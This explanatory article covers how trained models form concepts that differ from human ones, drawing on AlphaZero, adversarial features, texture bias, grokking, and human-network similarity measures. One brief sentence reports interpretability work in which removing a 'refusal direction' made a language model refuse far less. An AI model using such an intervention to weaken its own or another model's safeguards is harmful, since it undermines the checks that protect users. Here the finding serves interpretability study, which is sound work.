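# When machine-learned concepts differ from human ones: how they arise, how they are translated, and what scientists can explain with them

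## What a machine-learned concept is, and how it can differ from a human one

A machine-learned concept is a distinction that a trained model encodes and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Image classifiers, language models and game-playing programs all sort their inputs by such distinctions. The distinctions form during training because they help with the task; programmers do not write them in. Many match concepts that people already hold, but others, called divergent concepts, match none held by the people studying the model. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained models, have mostly looked for familiar concepts, but some now search for divergent ones, both to understand the models and to learn from them.

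AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe a position in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened Black king on f8. Most players would continue with Rxh5, a rook capture that presses the attack. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, a quiet queen move to White's back rank that begins to regroup the pieces slowly towards the other side of the board. The move takes pressure off the Black king and gives Black time to reorganise, but it starts the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

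Players often miss strong moves, but a short explanation usually makes them obvious afterwards. The only ready explanation for Qc1 is numerical. AlphaZero's search compared many continuations, and this one had the best estimated value at each step. That justifies the move but doesn't help a player know what to look for in the next game. There seems to be something to look for, because Schut and colleagues found further positions in which, by their analysis, the same internal pattern underlies AlphaZero's plan. They describe what the positions share roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

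### From an input to a direction

A neural network works on numbers. AlphaZero's network receives a chess position as 7,616 numbers, many of which mark whether a certain piece stands on a certain square. These pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. Training adjusts the weights. A layer's activation is the set of numbers it produces for one input. In AlphaZero's layer 19, one of the two layers that Schut and colleagues focused on, an activation has 16,384 numbers. The final part of the network turns these into a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end, and a search procedure uses both to explore continuations.

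A representation is a pattern in those internal numbers that stands for the input or for some property of it. The usual way to look for one is geometric. An activation *z* with 16,384 numbers is a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions, and a direction in that space is another list *v* of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score:

*v · z* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*z*ₙ

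In a toy layer with three numbers, the direction (1, 0, −1) gives the activation (5, 2, 1) a score of 4 and the activation (1, 2, 5) a score of −4. If chess positions with an exposed king consistently score high and those with a safe king score low, the direction measures king exposure, and researchers call it a concept vector.

Nothing guarantees that a network will represent concepts as directions, so the case for them is empirical. In one method, TCAV, researchers collect pictures of something they have a word for, such as stripes, and derive a vector from the network's activations for those pictures. They can then test whether the network's "zebra" output is sensitive to that vector, as AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) explains in summarizing a keynote by the interpretability researcher Been Kim. Language models provide stronger evidence. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci,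 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites work that isolated a direction tied to refusing requests. Removing it made the model refuse much less, and adding it made the model refuse more. Such interventions show that the model uses the direction, whereas a good score alone could be a coincidence of the examples.

A single direction can't capture every concept. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which they use for calendar arithmetic. Schut and colleagues assume that concepts are linear, but they call this a strong assumption and accept that their search may miss concepts with another shape.

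### A unit of useful knowledge

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means information that helps with some task. For example, someone who grasps the concept of a beak can pick out beaks on birds they have never seen. "Unit" means that the concept is minimal and contains nothing irrelevant. They express this mathematically as a preference for vectors whose entries are mostly zero. They then test whether another agent can learn a candidate concept from examples and do better on new cases, as it should if the concept is real and self-contained.

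The definition mentions neither words nor people, so a pattern inside AlphaZero can qualify before anyone has understood it, as intended. A program might rely heavily on a distinction that no other agent can learn from examples. That distinction would fail the transfer test but would still be a machine-learned concept in the wider sense used at the start. Schut and colleagues present transfer as one of many ways to apply their definition, and it is a sensible one for a project about teaching.

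Concepts also differ in what they apply to. "The bishops are on opposite colours" is true or false of a single position. The concept behind Qc1 applies to a sequence of positions, since the queen move is good because of where the pieces end up many moves later. Schut and colleagues call such concepts dynamic. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, use the term "concept" even more broadly, to include ways of grouping things, ways of evaluating them, and skills.

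### Two overlapping spaces

In her 2022 keynote, Kim drew two overlapping regions, H for what humans can represent and M for what machines can. H − M is what only humans can represent, and M − H is what only machines can. Her example for M − H was move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators found the move very strange, and it turned the game. Kim wants a language between people and machines that enlarges the overlap. ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*, the abstract of the talk, says that such a language will be imperfect but should still be useful.

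AlphaZero's concepts overlap substantially with human ones, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study of the same program, used probes, which are small models trained on activations to test whether a labelled property can be read from them. The probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. A system that learns alone can therefore arrive at much of what people know about the game, so researchers looking for M − H have to separate it from these shared concepts.

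H varies between languages and grows as people learn. Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while English speakers can call both "blue". Languages also vary sharply in how easily their speakers can name smells. Schut and colleagues picked chess partly because its long record gives a fair estimate of what humans know, which few other fields can offer.

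Pierucci and colleagues use the same letters differently. Their M contains every distinction that a model represents and uses, and their H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The diagram therefore leaves out human concepts that the model lacks. This suits a study of one model's internals, but it cannot show cases where a doctor or a chess player sees something that the model misses.

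### Three degrees of divergence

The mildest divergence is a familiar concept with shifted boundaries. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation in a language model that tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues prefer to write its concept as *sentiment* with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out. They expect the same of nearly everything in the overlap of Kim's two regions. For sentiment, they assume this difference rather than measure it. There is firmer evidence from image recognition. The essay *Been Kim* recounts an older result from a team at the University of Tübingen, who found that neural networks responded more to texture, such as the skin of an elephant, than to the animal's outline. A person and such a network would agree on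 most photographs of elephants while relying on different features, which makes this kind of divergence easy to miss.

Some concepts are further from ours, in that people lack them but could learn them. English has no word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a cosy warmth in company, yet an English speaker who spends some time in the Netherlands picks up the concept. The concept behind Qc1 seems to be of this kind. Schut and colleagues showed examples of AlphaZero's concepts to four world-class grandmasters, each of whom then solved a larger share of new puzzles, a result they present as a proof of concept. Hewitt and colleagues call these concepts "alien, but learnable". What is learnable depends on the learner. Both groups borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky the idea of a zone just beyond what a learner can do unaided, and a concept in that zone for a world champion may be far out of reach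 for a club player. Move 37 is harder to place. It was undisputedly a strong move, but Hewitt and colleagues note that nobody has yet understood the general concept behind it.

At the extreme, a model may draw a distinction that no human description adequately captures. Pierucci and colleagues call this a xeno-representation, and their illustrations are hypothetical. An internal pattern might respond to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, a late branch that alters a program's result, and a picture in which the apparent subject proves to be background. A person would say that all five overturn an expectation, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact that "overturned expectation" only approximates. Investigators could know where the pattern is, when it is active and what changes when they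 suppress it, and still be unable to say what it means.

An electronic nose is an artificial sense that records a smell as the combined response of an array of gas sensors over time. It groups chemicals differently from a human nose, so a model trained on its signals may learn distinctions that people can't sense or describe briefly.

Whether any trained model contains an untranslatable concept is an open question, partly because it is unclear what counts as an adequate translation. Hewitt and colleagues allow that any concept may be describable in natural language, if only at cumbersome length. On that view, there is no sharp line between concepts that seem untranslatable and concepts people can learn, and what is missing is a convenient word. Pierucci and colleagues hold that someone could list everything that activates a pattern, everything near it and every effect of changing it without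 having translated it. They are not quite consistent about how much they claim. In some places they describe concepts missing from the human repertoire, which would include AlphaZero's chess ideas before anyone had learned them. In others they make the much stronger claim that humans are incapable of representing the concepts.

### What does not count as divergence

Most of what goes on in a large network is opaque only because investigators have not examined it, which does not show that its concepts differ from human ones. Before anyone probed AlphaZero, all its chess concepts were unknown, and many turned out to be ordinary. A model's concept diverges when it differs from the concepts humans have, and that difference can remain after the most thorough inspection.

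A concept can differ from human ones without being a mistake. A model can make an error with a human concept, such as taking a wolf for a dog, and it can be right with an unfamiliar one, as AlphaZero was with Qc1. In chess, an unfamiliar concept is fairly easy to tell from a mistake because the result of the game provides a test. This is harder in other fields, where a distinction may work well on the data a model learned from but fail on everything else, making it both unfamiliar and wrong.

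Other ideas could have occurred to people but were unlikely to. Pierucci and colleagues cite a proposal to map an "alien space of science", made up of coherent research directions that existing research communities would probably not generate. Once somebody states such an idea, scientists can understand and test it with the concepts they already have. A centaur is new in the same way, since it is assembled from familiar parts. As a move, Qc1 belongs here too, because any player could have suggested it. But the grouping may be new, that is, whatever makes this position and certain others call for the same treatment.

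It can be hard to distinguish a new concept from an unusual combination of old ones. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine known principles in ways that depart from human practice, and that any verbal description of a new concept will resemble old ones because it uses words that already have meanings. A sceptic could argue that an unusual combination of known principles is just an unlikely idea. This objection is weaker if learning the combination helps people in chess positions they have not seen, which is why testing for transfer matters so much.

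### Why past data do not settle the categories

Two learners can face the same world, both do well in it, and still sort it differently. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) why this is always possible. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future date *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well. But if an emerald is first examined after *t*, the first statement implies that it is green and the second that it is blue.

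Whether a category looks simple depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Grue can seem like a trick because its definition mentions a date and the definition of green does not. Goodman answered this objection with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone brought up on grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker the definition of green mentions a date. Goodman argued that people rightly prefer green because it is entrenched, meaning that they and their predecessors have used it in prediction many times.

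The same data can fit many different concepts. Pierucci and colleagues note that *N* possible states can be divided into two groups in 2^*N* ways. If observations establish the correct group for *k* of those states, 2^(*N*−*k*) divisions still fit. For example, if there are ten states and the groups of six are known, sixteen divisions remain.

The elephant example is a real-life version of the puzzle. In ordinary photographs, nearly everything with an elephant's outline also has an elephant's skin, so a classifier that relies on outline and one that relies on skin can score equally well. They would classify a smooth bronze statue of an elephant differently. Goodman's argument implies that a model's success on past data, however complete, does not prove that it uses the category its users have in mind. The argument does not show that any particular model has learned a strange category. It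 also does not make all categories equally good, since the statue, like the first emerald after *t*, can show that one of them fails. A language model at least learns from text in which human categories are already entrenched, whereas AlphaZero had only the rules of chess and its own games.

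## How training produces concepts that people do not share

Many categories fit the same data, and Goodman's puzzle leaves open which of them a network will use. Programmers choose a network's layout, its training examples and a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Gradient descent then changes the network's weights in small steps that tend to lower the loss. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore describes neural networks as grown rather than built. Training tends to keep a distinction that lowers the loss, whether or not a person would have drawn it.

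### Patterns that people cannot see

Photographs contain regularities too faint for people to notice. Researchers found them through adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a network labelled a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such alterations often work because they change patterns that really predict the label. Many researchers had assumed that the networks were responding to random noise they had learned from their training images.

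They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most damaging permitted change *δ* to every image:

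average of the lowest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0

Suppose a measure of furriness averages 0.8, a faint pixel pattern averages 0.2, and the adversary can lower either by 0.5. Furriness falls to 0.3 and still helps, but the pixel pattern falls to −0.3 and points to the wrong class, which makes it a non-robust feature. Ordinary training ignores this difference. Both features help on unaltered images, so a network can lower its loss by using both.

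To test whether patterns people cannot see carry much information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they took a photograph of a dog and adjusted its pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these altered pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

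| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence, because in that version every image that looks like a dog has the same wrong label. A network that had learned only from what people see would have given the test dogs that label too, and scored close to zero. To score 43.7%, the network must often have relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones.

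In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the invisible patterns instead. They trained a network to withstand attacks, then generated new pictures that kept only what this network responded to. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a classifier that was fairly accurate and much harder to fool. When they used a standard network to generate the pictures, the classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on how the network learns.

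The account also explains why an alteration designed for one network often fools another. Two networks trained separately on similar data are likely to pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures. The architectures that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by alterations designed for another network.

Researchers soon qualified these findings. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information leaks into the version with random labels, enough to account for a small part of the accuracy of models trained on it. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit any useful pattern, so the explanation can't cover every case. Buckner reports that several groups, some of them sceptical, examined the findings and ended up replicating and extending them. Researchers still disagree about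 the causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition instead.

People may be able to perceive some of what networks respond to. Buckner describes an experiment in which volunteers looked at nonsense images and guessed, well above chance, which labels networks had given them. Those images differ from the near-invisible alterations in the mislabelled set, so the experiment does not show that people can perceive those alterations too. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They think researchers will have to build human preferences into training itself.

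### Shortcuts in the data

A network can also rely on something people see but would not treat as decisive, such as texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of sixteen categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were given the same pictures.

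When an answer matched one of the two cues, people followed shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, which were common because some of the artificial pictures were hard for everyone.

Networks can rely on texture because the local texture in the training photographs often indicates the class. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are far too small to show the outline of an animal. On ImageNet, its five best guesses included the right class 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50. Local texture is a shortcut, a pattern that lets a network classify most of the training examples correctly without using the property that people associate with the category.

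To block the shortcut, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which scrambled the texture but mostly kept the shape. The small-patch network, trained and tested on these pictures, scored only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them followed shape in 81% of its answers on the conflict pictures, up from 22%. The architecture could therefore learn shape, but training on ordinary photographs did little to encourage this. The network trained on repainted pictures also handled nearly all the tested distortions better, except blurring. A version trained on both kinds of picture and then tuned on ordinary ones scored 76.7% on ImageNet, slightly above the standard network's 76.1%.

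The four networks in the original comparison date from 2012 to 2015, and their scores can't be used to predict those of vision models from 2025 and 2026. Changing only the training images raised one architecture's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so researchers have to measure the bias again for each model and training set. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) is about measuring and strengthening shape bias in the same broad family of networks.

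### Different senses and different experience

People have a sense of similarity before they learn anything from data. In Buckner's account, the philosopher W. V. Quine answered Goodman by arguing that green things strike people as alike because noticing such likenesses helped their ancestors survive. A network has no such ancestry, and it may also receive measurements that people can't sense, as with the electronic nose. It may also find patterns that experts overlook in medical images they have studied for years, such as signs of a patient's sex or race. A program that plays chess against itself can play far more games than any person could in a lifetime, so it can pick up regularities too rare or too spread out for a human player to notice.

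Buckner's main scientific example is protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes on its shape. At its first appearance in the field's prediction contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that networks may succeed here by using "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread across the whole chain that people would find as hard to grasp as the faint patterns in photographs. Evolution plausibly did not equip people to see such patterns, but accurate predictions alone don't show which patterns a network used.

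### No requirement that a concept be teachable

Human concepts usually have to pass from one person to another. A category is unlikely to last long if nobody can point to examples of it or describe it to a beginner. An ordinary training loss doesn't require concepts to be teachable, so Schut and colleagues had to add that requirement with their transfer test after AlphaZero's training was over.

Training often includes some pressure towards a different sort of simplicity. A common method called weight decay steadily shrinks a network's weights, which favours solutions that need smaller weights. Such a solution can be highly regular and still look nothing like the way people do the task. The best-understood case is that of small networks that learned a kind of addition.

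### Adding with sines and cosines

Addition modulo *P* works like a clock with *P* hours, where one subtracts *P* as often as needed to keep the result between 0 and *P* − 1. Modulo 113, 55 + 71 = 126 − 113 = 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the network was never given the rules of addition. It received each number as one of 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55.

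Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the trained weights. The network places each number *a* on a circle, at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*P*. The whole number *k*, called a frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to *P* wind round the circle. The network then combines the two inputs in accordance with the school identities for the sum of two angles:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

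sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at zero and after every full turn, so the *c* that equals *a* + *b* modulo *P* gets the highest score.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with *k* = 1, each step round the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. These angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4, the position of the number 1. The first column of scores below is cos(2π(3 + 5 − *c*)/7). The next two columns repeat the calculation with the numbers wound round the circle two and three times.

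| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

One circle is enough to find the right answer, but 0 and 2 score fairly close to it. Adding the other circles widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another. The extra circles matter much more with 113 numbers, since the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998 on a single circle with *k* = 1.

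The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These frequencies make neighbours of numbers that people would not think of as close. On the circle with *k* = 14, a step of 8 is almost exactly a whole number of turns, so the neighbours of 20 are 12 and 28 rather than 19 and 21. Anyone who knows trigonometry can follow a written description of the method, but people don't learn to add this way.

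The evidence that the network computes this way is unusually strong. Of the 512 neurons in its main processing layer, 433 closely follow a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

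The training history shows why the network ended up with such an odd method. It quickly memorised its training pairs but for a long time failed on most others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking. The circular method had been developing gradually inside the network since roughly pass 1,400, and the jump came when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks didn't make the jump at all. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats grokking as the setting in which researchers have most completely shown how to track a mechanism as it forms.

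### The same task, another algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some also place numbers on circles but combine them differently. They call Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock, because it adds angles. In the other method, the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the slice gives the answer.

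A midpoint near the centre is hard to place, and the score therefore has an extra factor:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

In the example modulo 7, the factor for 3 and 5 is 0.62, so the right answer scores 0.62 instead of 1. For 3 and 6, which lie almost opposite each other, the factor is 0.22. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums differ. The trained networks compensate by using several circles, which give low scores for different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

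The extra factor also lets researchers tell the two methods apart from a network's outputs, even though both kinds of network answered every sum correctly. In a network without normal attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs, and the Clock formula about 75%. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer weighs its inputs against each other. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock, which has to multiply its inputs together, while wider networks and those with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza, which needs only absolute values.

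Many of the other networks used neither method. Only 34% of the single-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and among deeper ones the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues had deliberately varied the networks' design, so a typical design would not give these rates. But they left the non-circular solutions largely unexplained, even for such a simple task. The known solutions can look more or less different depending on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

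### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text that people wrote, and the circles they use to represent numbers look more familiar. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. All three models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, which together form a helix. The circle of 10 tracks the last digit and the circle of 2 tracks whether the number is even, both properties that people have words for.

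To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation for that number with a helix fitted to the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the model's own activation for the right number. In GPT-J, the middle layers combine the helices of the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and later layers use it to produce the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider this a form of the Clock, but they could not isolate the step that combines the helices, and the evidence is weaker for Llama. Other researchers have attributed arithmetic in language models to a collection of rules of thumb, and one model could use both kinds of process.

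Later work found the same circles in use beyond plain addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) located them in Llama with probes trained on sums, then altered the circles and changed the model's answers to questions about cyclic quantities. It concludes that Llama handles such questions by ordinary addition in base 10, which would mean that a model can handle a cyclic concept without a circle specific to that concept.

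Seemingly minor choices that programmers make for convenience can affect whether circles form, and therefore which concept a model acquires. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer, which cuts text into units, is the decisive factor. If an answer takes up several units, the model has to compute each one modulo 1000, and circles appear. If the whole answer is a single unit, other strategies also work, and whether circles appear depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

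### Real information or artefact

In modular addition, we can confirm mathematically that the circles are a sound way to get the answer. Most sciences have no such check, and scientists may still learn little about the thing they are studying from a pattern that predicts well. Buckner argues that the usual choice between signal and noise leaves out a third possibility, the artefact. Like a signal, an artefact can be useful for prediction, but it comes from how someone collected or processed the data.

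A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source is, but the flare was not in the scene, and its appearance depends on the lens. Buckner describes a stranger case from his time living in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a visual migraine. He had no such migraines anywhere else in the country, so the jagged pattern in his vision perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, even though the pattern was not a property of the forest.

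Dismissing a pattern because people can't see it would be equally wrong. Many birds have one more type of colour receptor than humans do, and they may see a striking contrast in plumage that looks dull to a person. Someone who dismissed that contrast as an artefact could not explain why a mating display works. What counts as an artefact also depends on purpose. Lens flare can spoil a photograph, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted hundreds of flares in his *Star Trek* film.

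Buckner proposes three ways to tell real information from an artefact. One is to trace its cause. Image-generating networks used to leave faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures, which engineers explained by finding the processing step responsible. Another is to check the result with several different methods, as sociologists do when they don't fully trust any single survey. The faint patterns in photographs pass a weak version of this test, since networks with different architectures detect them. But those networks all learned in much the same way from the same pictures, so they could share an artefact.

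The most demanding test of whether a learned concept is real is to intervene on the thing it describes. If changing an interaction fingerprint in a protein made the protein fold in a predictable new way, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is real. Nanda and colleagues intervened on their network instead, removing a frequency to show that the network used it. The same experiment on a protein model could show only whether the model uses the fingerprint. Buckner allows that some sciences may have to settle for weaker evidence, such as a pattern that holds up in many different situations although nobody can manipulate it.

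## Measuring how closely machine and human concepts agree

To measure how closely a network's concepts match human ones, researchers compare which things the network treats as alike with which things people treat as alike. A classifier's accuracy reveals little about this match, as the elephant example showed.

### Choosing the odd one out

In the triplet task, a person looks at three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), which describes a method for analysing such choices, uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone might pick the flamingo because the suit and the car are both manufactured.

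Whether people pair two objects depends on the third object shown with them. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. Researchers therefore show each pair with many different third objects and treat the similarity of two objects as the probability that people pair them. The best-known collection of these judgements covers 1,854 objects and is now part of the THINGS database.

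Researchers can give a vision network the same test. They run the three pictures through it and record one layer's activations for each. They then score each pair of pictures by multiplying the matching activations and adding the results, as with a concept vector. Suppose a toy layer has three activations, which are (3, 1, 0) for the suit, (2, 2, 0) for the car and (0, 1, 3) for the flamingo. The suit and the car score 8, the car and the flamingo 2, and the suit and the flamingo 1. The suit and the car have the highest score, so the flamingo is the odd one out.

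A network that chose at random would match a person a third of the time. People disagree with each other, so no network can match everybody, and researchers also work out a ceiling from how consistently people answer. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, 18 people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged 1,193 triplets of objects that had the same shape but different materials. The model's choices matched the human ones 47% of the time, which is clearly better than chance, but how far this falls below the ceiling depends on how often the people would have agreed with each other.

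*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a vision model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The models represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, but others badly, such as royal or sports-related objects.

### Comparing two tables of distances

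Representational similarity analysis compares how people and a network represent a whole set of objects. Researchers record the distance between every pair of objects, once for people and once for the network, and correlate the two tables. Human distances can come from ratings or triplet choices, and the network's distances come from its activations. The two tables can use different scales, because a correlation depends only on whether the same pairs are relatively close or far apart in both.

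A full table of the distances between an apple, a cherry, a hammer and a spanner has four rows and four columns. It contains every distance twice and has zeros where an object is compared with itself, which leaves six distances. The distances below are made up, and average 6 for the person and 5 for the network. The last column multiplies the person's difference from their average by the network's difference from its average.

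| Pair | Person | Network | Person − 6 | Network − 5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple, cherry | 2 | 1 | −4 | −4 | 16 |
| hammer, spanner | 2 | 3 | −4 | −2 | 8 |
| apple, hammer | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| apple, spanner | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| cherry, hammer | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| cherry, spanner | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The products add up to 36. The squared differences add up to 48 for the person and 30 for the network, so the correlation is

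*r* = 36 / √(48 × 30) = 0.95

This value is close to the maximum of 1, but the person and the network could still be grouping things for different reasons. The person might put the apple and the cherry together because they are fruit, and the network because they are round and red. The table can't distinguish between these reasons, since the only fruits in it are also the only round red things.

Adding a red snooker ball to the set would reveal the difference. Suppose the person places the ball at a distance of 8 from everything else, while the network places it at 1 from the apple and the cherry and at 7 from the tools. The correlation across all ten distances then falls to 0.50, although neither the person nor the network has changed. A researcher who didn't think to include the ball would have reported 0.95.

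### Which properties people and networks use

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for the dimensions that underlie similarity judgements in people and in a neural network. They used 4.7 million human triplet judgements from THINGS, and computed the choices of VGG-16, an image classifier that neuroscientists often use, on 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 pictures of the same objects.

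They then searched for a short list of scores for each object that would predict the choices. They allowed no negative scores and favoured zeros, so that each object would have only a few properties. The researchers call these properties dimensions, and people label each one afterwards by looking at the pictures that score highest on it. The human choices yielded 68 dimensions and the network's choices 70.

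Overall, the human and network similarities correlated at 0.55. Two experts then rated each dimension without knowing whether it came from people or from a network. They judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic, such as "food-related", while far more of the network's were visual, such as "round" or "green", or a mixture of the two. Four other networks also leaned towards visual dimensions, though the tendency was weaker in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions.

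Even dimensions with similar names could differ. People and VGG-16 each had a dimension that looked animal-related. Animals scored consistently high on the human dimension, but on the network's, some animals scored very low while cages and mesh scored high, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals. Mahner and colleagues had already checked the network's dimensions with three common interpretability techniques, one of which generates new pictures that score as high as possible, and all three had seemed to support the labels. They found the mismatch only when they compared the network with people, picture by picture.

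Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones mattered for a given choice. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and the network chose the same odd one out but relied on different dimensions, as in the apple and cherry example. The researchers acknowledge that human vision may also rely mainly on visual properties when it first recognises an object, so their result concerns judgements of similarity and may not hold for recognition.

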